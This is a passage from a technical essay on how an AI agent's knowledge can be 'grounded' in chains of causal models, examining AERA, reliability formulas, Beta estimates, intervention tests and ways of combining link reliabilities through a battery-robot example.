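He calls a complete connection from a piece of information to an explicit goal an implication, and writes it as ⟨Head, Body, Tail⟩. The head is the model of the information, the tail is the goal state, and the body is the ordered set of causal relations between them. If the agent finds no implication, the information is meaningless to it. The tail can also be a state to avoid. For example, the robot may work out from the same low reading that carrying on would leave it stranded in front of the fire exit.

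His formal definition has the agent reason forward from the information and backward from the goal. Read strictly, it would leave out the robot's first step, which goes backward from the reading to its cause. That would be a serious gap, since most sensor readings are effects of what they measure. But elsewhere in the thesis he notes that information and a goal may be connected through a common cause, which the agent then has to reconstruct first. The charge is such a cause, because it affects both the reading and how long the robot can keep working.

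Talevi also lets the agent fill gaps by induction and analogy. A robot that has just moved to a new building might assume that the dock there works like the one in the old building. That assumption gives it a chain to try, but the new link has no record of success yet, so the robot can't know whether the link would pass a reliability threshold.

To check whether a proposed chain has the right structure, Talevi borrows Pearl's criterion of d-separation, which identifies when controlling for one variable makes two others independent. In a simple chain, controlling for the middle variable makes the two ends independent. If the trip affects charging only by getting the robot docked, then among the occasions when the robot is docked, the length of the trip should not help predict whether the battery will charge. If charging fails more often after long trips in the log of those occasions, the chain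 is missing something, perhaps dirt that collects on the contacts along the way.

### Keeping half-finished chains

An agent may have to act before it finishes its search. Talevi calls an incomplete chain a partial implication. Such a chain either starts from the information and doesn't reach a goal, or starts from a goal and doesn't reach the information.

Suppose a person steps into the corridor just after the robot has worked back from "inspecting" to "docked", and the robot has to stop planning and brake. If its search could only return complete chains, it would have to start again. If it stores the partial chain, it can later resume from the last term, "docked", and needs only the travel model to reach an action. Computer scientists use the term "anytime algorithm" for a procedure like this, which can stop at any moment and still return something usable.

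The part of a chain that starts from the goal can stay valid longer than the part that starts from perception, because it depends on the robot's models and goals, which may not change for weeks, rather than on a reading that soon goes out of date. Talevi's formula for resuming a search rightly takes both the stored partial chains and the context the agent currently perceives, but the robot must also check that the stored part still fits that context. An hour later, it could reuse its route from "docked" to "inspecting" but would need a new voltage reading.

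A partial chain also doesn't ground anything yet, since the definition of grounded knowledge requires a complete one.

### Choosing which models to try

Talevi rejects exhaustive search for real situations because the number of possible chains can grow exponentially. Such a search tries every model that fits, then every model that fits those, and so on. If ten models fit at each step, there are 10,000 possible chains of four links. Searching from both ends helps, since two searches of two links each produce only 100 partial chains apiece. But for a chain of twelve links, each search would produce a million partial chains.

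The agent therefore needs to try the most promising models first. Talevi uses a measure of relevance that Nivel, Thórisson and two colleagues published in 2015. It combines urgency, which depends on how soon a matter needs attention, with likelihood, the degree to which the agent expects it to be true:

Urgency(x, t) = 1 − H(x, t) / (Hmax + U)

Value(x, t) = Urgency(x, t) × Likelihood(x, t)

H(x, t) is the time left at time t before x's deadline, and Hmax is the longest time left for anything the agent is currently considering. U is a positive constant that keeps the least urgent matter from scoring zero. A model's relevance is the highest value among its current predictions or goals, divided by the highest such value for any model in the system.

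Suppose one model predicts that the robot will stop in 10 minutes, with a likelihood of 0.80. Another predicts that a damp pipe joint will start dripping in 50 minutes, with a likelihood of 0.95. If U is 10 minutes, then:

- Stopping: (1 − 10/60) × 0.80 = 0.67
- Dripping: (1 − 50/60) × 0.95 = 0.16

The first model has a relevance of 1 and the second a relevance of 0.16/0.67, or about 0.24. The robot works on its battery first, although it is more certain about the joint.

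The value of pursuing a goal falls as the agent becomes more confident that the goal will come about anyway. If a caretaker is already carrying the robot to its dock, the robot needn't plan a route.

Once the deadline has passed, H is 0, so the formula wrongly gives the highest possible urgency, 1. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013) uses the same formula but describes the urgency of an expired goal as zero. A program that followed the formula literally would give top priority to matters it could no longer do anything about, unless it removed them first.

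Urgency and likelihood also leave out how much is at stake. A lift door that will certainly close in two seconds scores higher than a battery that will probably fail in ten minutes. Talevi brings in importance only when he compares complete implications:

R = G × (sum of the models' relevance) / (n × total number of variables)

Here G is the importance of the goal and n is the number of models. He divides by n because long chains are slower to run and more likely to contain a model that the agent will later discard. But dividing a sum by the number of its terms gives the average, so only the total number of variables penalises length. If every model has three variables and the average relevance is the same, a chain of four models scores half as much as a chain of two.

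While building a chain, Talevi's procedure adds only the most relevant candidate at each step. This saves a great deal of work, but it can miss the only chain that exists. If the travel model scores below a model of the lift's timetable, the procedure explores the timetable model first, and the robot may run out of time before it returns to the travel model.

### How AERA builds its models

AERA, the system in which Thórisson and Talevi say they have a rudimentary implementation of their theory, builds chains like this while it runs. Nivel and colleagues start it from a small piece of hand-written code called a seed, which contains drives (top-level goals) and top-level models that connect the drives to things the system can observe. The system needs these models because no sensor can directly detect whether a drive such as "keep operating successfully" is being met. A programmer might therefore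 write a model that counts a reward from the owner as success. People thus choose the last link to a top-level goal, and AERA learns most of the links below it.

It learns from surprise. When it makes a prediction or sets a goal, it also starts a small program that collects possible explanations in case of an unexpected result. If the prediction fails, or the goal succeeds without any model having predicted it, this program goes through the recent inputs as follows:

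1. It discards inputs that existing models have already used.
2. It takes a remaining input as the left side of a new model and the surprising event as the right side.
3. It replaces specific values with variables, so that the model can apply to other cases.
4. It looks for simple equations that connect the variables on the two sides.

Nivel and colleagues describe this as closer to guessing than proving. AERA treats an earlier event as a possible cause of a later one, then tests the resulting models by their predictions. This kind of learning could lead the robot to infer that a dark corridor gives it a good charge. Nivel and colleagues acknowledge that AERA has difficulty with hidden causes, like the staff in that example. The 2013 version also doesn't design experiments to fill gaps in its knowledge.

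AERA can learn conditions for its models, too. In one example, it learns which bus goes to Reykjavik University. Two yellow number 19 buses with different licence plates go there, and yellow buses numbered 14 and 15 don't. From the two number 19 buses, it forms a condition that leaves the plate open, and if this keeps working, it will drop the narrower conditions that name a particular plate. A condition can also predict that another model will fail. For example, the robot could learn that its charging model doesn't work when the light on the dock is off.

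Before it commits to a subgoal, AERA simulates the result and looks for conflicts. It drops a plan that it predicts would defeat a goal of greater expected value, and it drops a subgoal if it expects to reach the same end in a better way. The robot would discover in this step that the quickest route to the dock passes the fire exit, where it might get stuck.

AERA keeps one reliability value for each model, based on how often the model's predictions come true. A single value doesn't suit the robot's reading link. The model predicts a low reading from a low charge, and it might be right every time, but the robot uses it to infer a low charge from a low reading. The robot's figure of 0.98 is the share of low readings that really come from a low charge. If a corroded terminal started producing false low readings, that share would fall while the model's predictions stayed as accurate as before.

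AERA uses two reliability thresholds to handle models that perform badly. If a model's reliability falls below the first, AERA phases it out. The model still makes predictions so that AERA can check whether they come true, but other active models can't use them. It can return to normal use if it improves. If its reliability falls below the second, lower threshold, AERA deletes it. AERA bases these decisions on a fixed number of cases so that a long record doesn't outweigh recent failures, which lets it react faster when the environment changes. A separate process removes the models that have gone unused the longest.

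The first threshold works almost like θ in the definition of grounded knowledge, since a chain can't use a model that falls below it. But AERA can raise both thresholds when it is short of computing power, to reduce the number of active models. If a heavy workload pushed the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90, the travel model would become inactive and the robot's chain would break. Raising the threshold is a reasonable way to save computing time, but it makes the threshold an odd standard for knowledge, because whether the robot's knowledge is grounded would depend on its processor's workload.

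### Learning to conduct an interview

Nivel and colleagues tested S1, an AERA-based system, by having it watch two people talk and then take the place of either one. The two people, both developers of the system, met as avatars in a virtual room with a table between them. S1 received their tracked movements, the words from a speech recogniser and measurements of their tone of voice.

In the first experiment, the interviewer asked the interviewee to pick up and move coloured cubes and spheres. S1's seed contained commands for moving its hand, grabbing, releasing and pointing, along with models of what these commands do. It also contained a few top-level goals. One was to please the interviewer, which counted as achieved when the interviewer said "thank you" or asked a new question. In the second experiment, the two people discussed how to recycle six objects, including a glass bottle and a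 newspaper. They used a vocabulary of 100 words, and S1 received no grammar.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Task | moving objects on request | interview about recycling |
| Observation time | about 2.5 minutes | about 20 hours |
| Turns observed | about 17 | about 8,000 |
| Errors afterwards | 0 | 0 |

S1 learned chains of several links. It learned that to move an object, it first had to grab the object and then move its hand. As interviewer, it learned that it could get the same result by asking the other person to move the object. In the second experiment, it had seen the interviewer interrupt when time was running out. When a human interviewee deliberately gave long answers early on, which S1 had not seen before, it predicted that the interview would overrun and interrupted the person.

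These results are impressive for a system that started with so little, and when S1 took over a role, its own actions had the effects that its models predicted. But the absence of errors is weaker evidence than it seems. Nivel and colleagues let S1 observe until it could predict all the main types of event, and only then tested it. They judged errors by inspecting videos, and S1 talked to the same people it had learned from. They also don't report how many turns the tests had. If the first test had about 17 turns in each role, a system that made a mistake on one turn in ten would still complete a role without mistakes about one time in six (0.9¹⁷ ≈ 0.17).

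In the second experiment, the sentences S1 could say included one about plastic coming from petroleum. The seed rewarded an interviewee for speaking, so S1 had a chain from hearing a question, through saying a suitable sentence, to its goal. This chain could ground S1's knowledge of how interviews go, but it doesn't give S1 any models of plastic or petroleum. The chain would have been just as good if the developers had taught S1 that plastic comes from milk.

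The experiment measured behaviour and didn't test the definition of grounded knowledge, which appeared 11 years later. Nivel and colleagues did not compare actions that rested on a chain of sufficiently reliable models with actions that didn't. *Publications*, OpenAERA's list of AERA-related research, includes later papers on transfer learning (2020), causal reasoning under uncertainty (2023) and self-explanation (2023). As of May 2026, its newest entries were from 2023, so none of them can be a test of the definition as Thórisson and Talevi published it in 2024. In 2023, Talevi also described implementing his procedure as future work.

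Such a test looks feasible because AERA records the model, the input and the output each time it applies a model to make a prediction. An experimenter could use these records to reconstruct the chain behind each action, check whether every link reached θ, and compare the success rate of the actions that pass with that of the rest. If the grounded actions did no better than the others at any value of θ, the definition would have little practical use.

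### Perception and planning as mirror images

The LessWrong essay *Idealized Agents Are Approximate Causal Mirrors (+ Radical Optimism on Agent Foundations)* presents a similar picture but starts from the question of what an ideal agent with unlimited computing power would do.

On the perception side, the agent starts from what it senses and works back to the causes, then to the causes of those causes. Someone who sees a news article can ask who wrote it, what events it describes and what led to them. On the action side, the agent starts from the state it wants and works back through what would bring it about until it reaches its own actions. Between these two searches, the agent simulates forward from the inferred past to predict what will happen while it is still deciding.

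This describes the robot's chain better than Talevi's formal definition does. Going from the reading to the charge is a step from effect to cause, like going from "docked" to "set off". The forward simulation in the middle also matters for a robot with a low battery, because if it needs two minutes to plan, it should plan for the charge it will have in two minutes.

The essay extends the symmetry by treating a goal as a target probability distribution over states of the world, so that planning, like inference, means carrying a distribution back from effects to causes. A commenter pointed out a difference between planning and inference. Suppose the robot's target distribution for getting its battery charged gives 0.7 to the dock and 0.3 to calling the caretaker. Matching this distribution would mean calling the caretaker three times in ten, whereas maximising expected utility means going to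 the dock every time. In inference, by contrast, a robot that finds a low charge 70% likely and a faulty sensor 30% likely should keep both possibilities in mind.

Working backward can also be much harder than working forward, and several comments on the essay give examples from cryptography. A robot may have a perfect model of a keypad, in which the right code opens the door, but still be unable to work backward from "the door is open" to which of 10,000 four-digit codes to enter. AERA's designers avoid this problem by limiting its equations to linear functions that are easy to invert. If distance is speed multiplied by time, for example, the system can divide distance by time to find the speed it needs. This keeps backward chaining simple, but AERA has to approximate more complicated relations by applying linear ones repeatedly.

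The essay acknowledges that no real agent could be a complete mirror, because it would have to be as large as the universe and would loop endlessly when modelling itself or other agents that were modelling it. Real agents use shortcuts. For example, a reader can infer an event from a news article without thinking about the witnesses and editors in between, although what the reader has learned about articles still reflects how those people work. The essay leaves open how agents should simplify, and describes a theory of this as the last major piece missing from research on agency. The relevance measure is one practical but crude answer to this problem.

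The two accounts differ most on shortcuts. A robot might have learned to head for the dock whenever its battery reading is low, without representing the charge, the trip or the dock's effect. On the essay's view, the robot could still be an approximate mirror, because its habit reflects the causal structure of the building. Under the chain definition, its knowledge wouldn't be grounded, because it has no links whose reliability it could look up. If the dock moved to another floor, a robot with separate models could replace the travel model and keep the other three, but the robot with the habit would have to learn the whole response again.

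The essay's author isn't sure whether the idea is a real insight or "a fake framework", and offers no experiment. The essay also gives no measure of reliability, so the robot can't use it to decide whether a trip that succeeds 85 times in 100 is good enough to include in a plan.

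## Measuring the reliability of one link

Before an agent can compare a link with a threshold, it has to turn its experience of the link into a number. For AERA, Nivel and colleagues do this with a simple formula. If a model has made e predictions and e⁺ of them came true, then

Reliability = e⁺ / (e + 1)

Nine successes in ten predictions give 9/11, or 0.82. Ninety in a hundred give 90/101, or 0.89, although the success rate is 0.90 in both cases. A model that has never made a prediction gets 0. The formula equals the success rate times e/(e + 1), which Nivel and colleagues call the model's experience. Talevi uses the same formula and credits it to *Anytime Bounded Rationality* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2015).

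Because of the extra 1, even a model that has never failed needs four successes to reach a threshold of 0.80, nine to reach 0.90 and 19 to reach 0.95. If AERA applied the formula only to a model's latest 20 cases, no model could score above 20/21, or about 0.95.

The count also depends on what the agent accepts as a success. Suppose the robot reaches the dock on 85 of 100 trips, but within five minutes on only 70. A model that predicts docking within five minutes has a success rate of 0.70. AERA's predictions include times, and Nivel and colleagues warn that overly strict time limits would make many otherwise good models fail. AERA therefore adjusts the limits in a model's conditions to the average intervals it has observed. This raises the model's score by making its predictions less precise, so two reliabilities are comparable only if the predictions are about equally precise.

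### What to assume about an untested model

Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed another estimate in the eighteenth century. After s successes in n trials, his rule of succession puts the probability of success on the next trial at (s + 1)/(n + 2). The rule assumes that, before any trials, every success rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so an untested model gets an estimate of 0.50.

Laplace's rule is a special case of an estimate based on the Beta distribution, which describes how plausible each possible success rate is. The distribution has two parameters, a and b, which work like imaginary successes and failures that the agent starts with. The average of the distribution after n trials is

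(a + s) / (a + b + n)

Laplace's rule sets both a and b to 1. An engineer who has seen similar routes work about four times in five might start with a = 8 and b = 2. AERA's formula has the same form with a = 0 and b = 1, so an untested model starts as if it had already failed once.

| Record | Success rate | AERA | Laplace | Beta with a = 8, b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no trials | none | 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
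| 1 of 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| 9 of 10 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| 90 of 100 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

The choice of starting score hardly matters after a hundred trials, but at the start it can determine whether the model is ever tested. Suppose the robot could take a service lift as a new route to the dock. It can't find out how well the route works until it takes the lift, but if every plan needs links of at least 0.80, a starting score of 0 or 0.50 rules the lift out, so the score never changes. Starting from the engineer's 0.80 would let the robot try the route, but that is a bad idea if her experience comes from very different buildings and a failed trip would leave the robot stranded. It would be safer to keep the low score and test the lift when the battery is full.

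The Beta distribution also shows how uncertain an estimate is. Under Laplace's assumption, nine successes in ten trials give a 95% chance that the true rate lies between 0.59 and 0.98. After ninety successes in a hundred, the range is 0.83 to 0.94. Both records pass a threshold θ of 0.80, but after ten trials there is about a 32% chance that the true rate is below it. This is a good reason to store the number of trials beside the estimate.

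### How many trials it takes

Suppose an engineer wants to know whether the travel link has a true rate of 0.85 or 0.95, and she accepts a 5% chance of error either way. A standard approximation for the number of trips she needs is

n = [1.645 × (√(0.85 × 0.15) + √(0.95 × 0.05)) / (0.95 − 0.85)]² ≈ 90

The number 1.645 comes from the normal distribution, which has 5% of its area more than 1.645 standard deviations above the average.

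Exact binomial probabilities give a similar answer. She could conclude that the link's reliability is 0.95 if at most nine of 100 trips fail, and 0.85 otherwise. She would then misjudge a 0.95 link 2.8% of the time and a 0.85 link 5.5% of the time. With only 20 trips and a limit of one failure, these error rates rise to 26% and 18%.

At two trips a day, 100 trips take 50 days. Smaller differences take much longer to detect, and telling 0.85 from 0.90 would need about 470 trips. The calculation also assumes that trips fail independently. If the lift is out of order for a week and the robot fails 14 times, all 14 failures have the same cause, and counting them separately would make the estimate look far more certain than it is.

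### Which trials to count

Even a long record can give the wrong reliability for the robot's next trip. Suppose the robot reaches the dock on 97 trips in 100 when the corridor is empty, but on only 60 in 100 when it is crowded. If the corridor is empty for two trips in three, the average is about 0.85, the figure the robot has used so far. If θ is 0.80, a robot using this average will rely on the link even in a crowded corridor, where it will fail 40 times in 100. Raising θ to 0.90 prevents that, but the link then breaks the chain even in an empty corridor, where it is reliable enough.

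Philosophers of probability call this the reference class problem. One trip belongs to many classes, such as trips in general, trips through a crowded corridor and trips on a Monday evening, and each class has its own success rate. Goldman's process reliabilism faces much the same difficulty, known as the generality problem. Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. This is sensible, but it doesn't always pick out one class. If the robot has plenty of data on crowded corridors and on Monday evenings, but has made only two trips through a crowded corridor on a Monday evening, it still has two rates to choose between.

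Splitting the record by context helps only if the robot can detect the context before it sets off. The difference between the rates should also be larger than chance would explain, and large enough to affect what the robot does. Crowding meets these conditions if the robot's camera can see the corridor. The difference between 0.97 and 0.60 is so large that about 25 trips of each kind would normally reveal it.

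Measuring each rate accurately takes more trips. If one trip in three meets a crowd, the robot needs 300 trips to collect 100 crowded ones. Five yes-or-no features produce 32 combinations, so 100 trips for each would require 3,200 trips even if all the combinations were equally common. At two trips a day, that would take more than four years. Testing many features also produces false discoveries. If the robot tests 20 irrelevant features with a 5% chance of error on each, about one of them will seem important on average.

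A Beta estimate is a compromise between the robot's overall success rate and its success rate in crowded corridors. The robot can start its estimate for crowded corridors at the overall average of 0.85 and give that average the weight of ten trips. After six successes in ten crowded trips, the estimate is (8.5 + 6)/20, or about 0.73. After sixty in a hundred, it is about 0.62. The estimate stays close to the overall average when the robot has made few crowded trips and moves toward the crowded-corridor rate as it makes more.

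AERA handles contexts by learning conditions for its models, such as the condition that yellow number 19 buses go to Reykjavik University. Nivel and colleagues give this condition a score of 2/3 after two such buses have gone there. They lower it to 2/5, the score for two successes in four cases, after the number 14 and number 15 buses go elsewhere. But the condition never applied to those two buses. Counting only the cases it covers would keep the score at 2/3, which is the better number for someone deciding whether to board a number 19.

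### Testing a link by acting

Even in the right context, a model's high success rate can come from a common cause, as with the dark corridor and the good charge. Suppose the robot needs to get through a service door that the caretaker unlocks. He is in the building half the times the robot checks. When he is in, he always plays the radio, and the door is unlocked 95% of the time. When he is out, the radio is off and the door is unlocked 5% of the time.

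A learner that only watches could form the model "if the radio is on, the door is unlocked". This prediction comes true 95 times in 100, and AERA's formula would give it a score of 0.94, higher than the robot's travel and charging links have. Now suppose the robot can switch on the radio remotely:

P(unlocked | radio on) = 0.95

P(unlocked | do(radio on)) = 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.50

The door is unlocked half of the time anyway, so switching on the radio achieves nothing.

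The robot can find this out with a randomised test:

1. It chooses occasions on which it can safely switch the radio either on or off.
2. On each occasion, it uses a random number to decide which to do.
3. It checks the door after a fixed time and records the result, whether or not the door is unlocked.
4. It compares how often the door was unlocked with the radio on and with the radio off.

With ten occasions of each kind, the robot should find the door unlocked about five times in each group. If it had found the door unlocked at least nine times with the radio on, that would have been good evidence of an effect, since the chance of that happening without an effect is only about 1%.

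The random number matters because an agent's ordinary actions can mislead it too. If the robot switched on the radio only when it could hear people in the building, the caretaker would usually be in and the door unlocked. Switching on the radio would then seem to work, even though it has no effect on the door. Counting successful actions separately from successful predictions therefore helps, but the timing of the robot's actions must also not depend on the suspected common cause.

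The travel and charging links need this test because they begin with something the robot does, so the robot needs their success rates under intervention. For the reading link, the passive success rate is the right one, because the robot uses the reading to infer its charge and doesn't try to change the charge by changing the reading.

### Removing false links in simulated robots

*Autonomous Causal Generalization* (Sheikhlar, 2024), a PhD thesis from Reykjavik University, applies two tests of this kind to robots. The agent first learns correlations, then removes the ones that fail an intervention test. To test whether one observed variable affects another, the agent changes the starting value of the first, keeps all other starting values and all commands the same, and checks whether the second behaves differently. To test a command, it changes only that command and keeps all starting values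 the same. Because measurements are noisy, the agent compares distributions of results rather than single values.

Sheikhlar tried this with four simulated robots that had to meet at one point. Each robot had two position coordinates and two commands. The model predicted all eight coordinates from their previous values and the eight commands:

V(T) = A · V(T − 1) + B · CMD(T − 1)

V contains the positions, CMD contains the commands, and the matrices A and B, which have 128 entries in total, contain the strength of each influence. A model fitted to the robots' movements by least squares contained false connections between different robots. After the tests, only 16 entries remained, and each coordinate depended only on its own previous value and its own command.

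The robots then met from starting positions not used in training. When a single robot used the tested model to follow a circle, the model predicted positions with less error than the purely correlational one. This is good evidence that removing false links can help a model work in a new task. But Sheikhlar acknowledges that the method requires the agent to intervene on every variable, which is impractical when there are many, and to observe every relevant variable. He tested the method separately from AERA.

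The simulation also made the tests easier than they would be in a building, because an experimenter can restart a simulated robot from almost the same conditions. The inspection robot can't replay Monday evening with the same staff in the same places, so it needs to make random choices on many occasions.

### Starting values for a new situation

When an agent enters a new situation, it has no record of how reliable a link is there. Testing the link by acting helps, because a mechanism often keeps working when the goal or the starting conditions change. For example, the brake pedal still slows the car on an unfamiliar street. But ice can make the pedal less reliable even though the link is still causal, so the agent needs a new estimate of the link's success rate.

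Sheikhlar proposes basing the first estimate on similarity. The agent looks for a model whose effect matches its goal and compares the model's conditions with the new situation. It drops the conditions that don't match and gives the resulting, more general model a starting reliability:

starting reliability = matching conditions / all conditions in the original model

If the new model works, its reliability rises. If it fails, the agent learns an exception that stops it from using the model in similar cases. His general definition of similarity divides by all the features found in either the model or the situation, so extra features in the situation would lower the value. In the experiments, he divides by the model's conditions alone.

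He added this method to AERA and tested it on a simulated robot arm. In one experiment, the arm learned to pick up a small cube with a narrow grip and a large cube with a wide grip. It then had to pick up a large sphere, a small sphere and a large cylinder. For the large sphere, three of the four conditions matched and only the shape differed, so the wide grip started at 0.75. The wide grip worked, and the arm then chose the correct grip for the other two objects, having learned to consider size and ignore shape.

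Another experiment showed how similarity can mislead. The arm had learned to turn its hand before gripping a small grey rectangular block, and to grip a sphere directly. It then had to pick up a large blue block:

| Plan | Matching conditions | Starting reliability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| grip directly, as with the sphere | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | failed |
| turn the hand, then grip, as with the earlier block | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | succeeded |

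The arm tried the direct grip, which had the higher value and took fewer steps. After it failed, the arm recorded that a direct grip doesn't work on a rectangular object when the hand and the object point in different directions. It turned its hand for the next block and succeeded, and it correctly used the direct grip on a cylinder.

The failure came from giving every condition the same weight, so colour counted as much as shape even though colour has no effect on a grip. If the designer had left out colour and size, the plan based on the earlier block would have scored 6 of 6 and the direct grip 5 of 6, and the arm would have turned its hand on the first attempt. The 0.875 therefore measures how much two descriptions have in common, which depends on the features someone chose to describe, whereas the 0.85 for the robot's trips is a success rate.

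Such a starting value is still useful if the agent gives it little weight. The robot could treat 0.75 as three imaginary successes and one imaginary failure. One real success would raise the estimate to 0.80, and one real failure would lower it to 0.60.

Learning an exception from a single failure is riskier. A physical gripper with a reliability of 0.95 fails about once in 20 attempts for no reason the agent can see, and an agent that forms an exception each time will gradually rule out plans that work. Sheikhlar considers learning from one failure an advantage over ONA, a version of NARS that needs several failures before it makes such a revision. He is right for simulations where the same action nearly always has the same result.

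The two experiments contain seven attempts on new objects, of which six succeeded. Even if all seven were comparable, under Laplace's assumption we could only say with 95% probability that the true success rate was between 0.47 and 0.97. They weren't quite comparable, because the arm was learning between attempts. The examiners accepted the thesis but wrote that it would have been stronger if the examples had been "a bit more complex and diverse".

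## Working out the reliability of the whole chain

Before the robot sets off, it needs to know how likely all four of its links are to hold tonight. Thórisson and Talevi grade grounding by the weakest link, which gives the robot 0.85. In AERA, Nivel and colleagues multiply the reliabilities along a chain, which gives 0.73 for the robot's four links. Talevi left the reliability of whole chains to future work, but he expected it to depend on the reliability of each model, the length of the chain, and how reliable the chain is when the agent treats it as a single piece of knowledge.

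The choice of rule can reverse a decision. Suppose one plan has ten links, each 0.85 reliable, and another has two links, one 0.84 reliable and the other 0.99. By the weakest-link rule, the ten-link plan is slightly better. But if the links fail independently, the ten-link plan holds about 20 times in 100 and the two-link plan about 83 times.

### The weakest link, the product and the bounds

A link holds on a given occasion if its effect would follow from its cause. The charging link holds tonight if docking would recharge the battery, whether or not the robot gets to the dock. If the links have reliabilities r₁ to rₙ, the probability R that all of them hold lies between two limits:

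1 − [(1 − r₁) + … + (1 − rₙ)] ≤ R ≤ min(r₁, …, rₙ)

The upper limit is the weakest link's reliability, because the chain can't hold on an occasion when that link fails. The lower limit comes from the worst case, in which no two links ever fail on the same occasion, so that all their failure rates add up. (If the sum exceeds 1, the lower limit is 0.)

Multiplication gives a value between these limits. Each factor is at most 1, so the product can't exceed the smallest factor. It also can't fall below the lower limit, because (1 − a)(1 − b) = 1 − a − b + ab, which is at least 1 − a − b. The same step works for every further link.

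| Chain | Lower limit | Product | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|---|
| the robot's four links | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| ten links at 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| forty links at 0.85 | 0 | 0.0015 | 0.85 |

The robot's chain has a reliability of 0.85 only if every failure in the other three links coincides with a failed trip. Its reliability drops to 0.70 if the 2 wrong readings, 15 failed trips, 10 failed charges and 3 failed resumptions in every 100 all happen on different occasions. The choice between the rules matters little for four good links but a great deal for ten. Judged by its weakest link, the forty-link chain would pass a threshold θ of 0.80, even though it holds only about three times in 2,000 if failures are independent.

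The weakest-link rule suits a steel chain because every link carries the same load and the weakest gives way first. The robot's links face separate hazards, such as a corroded terminal, a crowd in the corridor and an unplugged dock, so even the best link adds some risk. The weakest link's reliability is therefore only an upper limit on the chain's reliability, reached if the other links fail only when the weakest one does. That makes it a poor measure of how well grounded the robot's knowledge is.

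An engineer who knows nothing about how the failures are related can still rely on the lower limit. It is the right number to use when a failure would be serious, for example if a stranded robot would block the fire exit. As the chain gets longer, though, the limit soon falls to 0 and is no longer informative.

### When multiplication is exact

Multiplying doesn't always require independence. Probability theory allows the following for any set of links:

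R = P(L₁) × P(L₂ | L₁) × P(L₃ | L₁, L₂) × …

Here L₁ means that the first link holds, and P(L₂ | L₁) is the probability that the second link holds when the first does. The product is therefore exact if the agent measures each link only when all the earlier links held.

The robot already comes close to doing this, because it can test the charging link only after it has docked. But its record may also include nights when it docked with a half-full battery after the staff had gone home. Nobody unplugs the dock at that hour, so those nights raise the link's average success rate without showing how often charging works after a low-battery trip in the afternoon. To estimate the reliability of the whole chain, the robot should count only the dockings that followed a low reading and a completed trip.

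Suppose the building is quiet on half of the occasions and busy on the other half:

| | Quiet | Busy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Charging | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.90 |

The probability that both links hold is 0.5 × 0.97 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.73 × 0.82, or 0.775. Multiplying the averages, 0.85 and 0.90, gives 0.765. This is too low because most failed trips happen at busy times, so the trips that reach the dock are more often quiet ones. Charging works on 91% of all trips that reach the dock, and multiplying 0.85 by 0.91 gives the correct answer, apart from rounding.

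An error of 0.01 hardly matters, but a condition that affects every link can cause a larger error in a longer chain. Suppose a chain has ten links that never fail when the building is quiet and each have a reliability of 0.90 when it is busy. If the building is busy on half of evenings, each link's average reliability is 0.95. Multiplying these averages gives 0.60, but the whole chain works on 0.67 of occasions. Neither figure applies to a particular evening. The chain's reliability is 1 on a quiet evening and 0.35 on a busy one, so a robot whose camera shows a crowd should use 0.35.

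Dependence can also make the product too high. If the building cut power to the dock whenever the corridors were empty, charging would tend to fail just when the trip succeeded.

### How AERA combines its numbers

Nivel and colleagues give every sensor reading a likelihood of 1. Each time AERA uses a model to derive a prediction, it multiplies:

Likelihood(prediction) = Likelihood(input) × Reliability(model)

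For a robot that sets off with a charge already known to be low, the formula gives 0.85 for the prediction "docked", 0.77 for "charged" and 0.74 for "inspecting". AERA uses a separate calculation for inferred causes, such as a low charge inferred from a low reading, so this formula doesn't cover that link in the robot's chain.

AERA also multiplies as it works backward from a goal, starting from a likelihood that the programmer assigned to the top-level goal. If that number is 0.90, the subgoal of setting off gets 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.90 × 0.85, or 0.67, whereas the same three models gave 0.74 in the forward direction. Because the result includes a number the programmer chose, it can't be an estimate of how often the robot will succeed, even though Nivel and colleagues describe a goal's likelihood as its likelihood of being reached. It works better for setting priorities.

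When AERA combines facts into one state, it uses the weakest-link rule, which gives the state the lowest likelihood among its parts. Suppose the robot is 95% sure that the dock has power and 90% sure that its contacts are clean. AERA would give "powered and clean" a likelihood of 0.90, whereas treating the facts as independent and multiplying their likelihoods would give 0.855. With ten facts at 0.95 each, AERA would still give 0.95, and multiplying would give 0.60. A programmer who lists ten requirements as parts of one state will therefore get a much higher likelihood than one who arranges them as ten steps, even if the robot depends on all ten either way.

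For alternatives, Talevi describes the opposite rule, which gives the effect the likelihood of its most likely precondition. If the robot could recharge at a dock with probability 0.73 or from a cable with probability 0.60, the combined figure would be 0.73. This is the lowest possible value, because having both options can't be worse than having only the better one. For a set of requirements, taking the lowest likelihood gives the highest possible value. AERA's family of rules can therefore overestimate the likelihood for requirements and underestimate it for alternatives, and I have found no argument that these errors would cancel.

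AERA has a safeguard that the definition of grounded knowledge lacks. Besides its thresholds on models, it has a threshold on likelihoods, and a prediction or other term that falls below it can't serve as input to any further model. Since likelihoods shrink with every step, this limits the whole chain. With a threshold of 0.50 and models at 0.95, the fourteenth prediction has a likelihood of 0.49, so AERA doesn't use it as input, even though every model in the chain is good.

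Talevi's idea of treating the chain as a single piece of knowledge leads to another discrepancy. Suppose the robot has completed the four steps nine times and never failed. AERA's formula e⁺/(e + 1) gives each model 9/10, so the chain gets 0.9⁴, or 0.66. If AERA had stored the four steps as one model, the same nine successes would give that model 0.90. The results differ because the "+ 1" adds an imaginary failure to every model, so the chain includes four of them instead of one.

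A record of the complete chain requires no assumption about whether the links are independent. However, the robot needs many complete runs to build one, and a new chain has no such record even when all its links are familiar. The record is most useful as a check. If the robot completes the chain on only 55 of 100 occasions, something is wrong, because if its four numbers were right, no pattern of dependence could bring the true rate below 0.70, and chance would rarely produce so large a gap.

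### Merging and splitting links

With θ at 0.80, the robot's chain is unbroken. Suppose the robot merges travel and charging into one model, "setting off now gets the battery charged". If the two links fail independently, the new model's reliability is 0.85 × 0.90 = 0.765. This is below θ, so the chain breaks, although the robot reaches the dock and recharges exactly as often as before.

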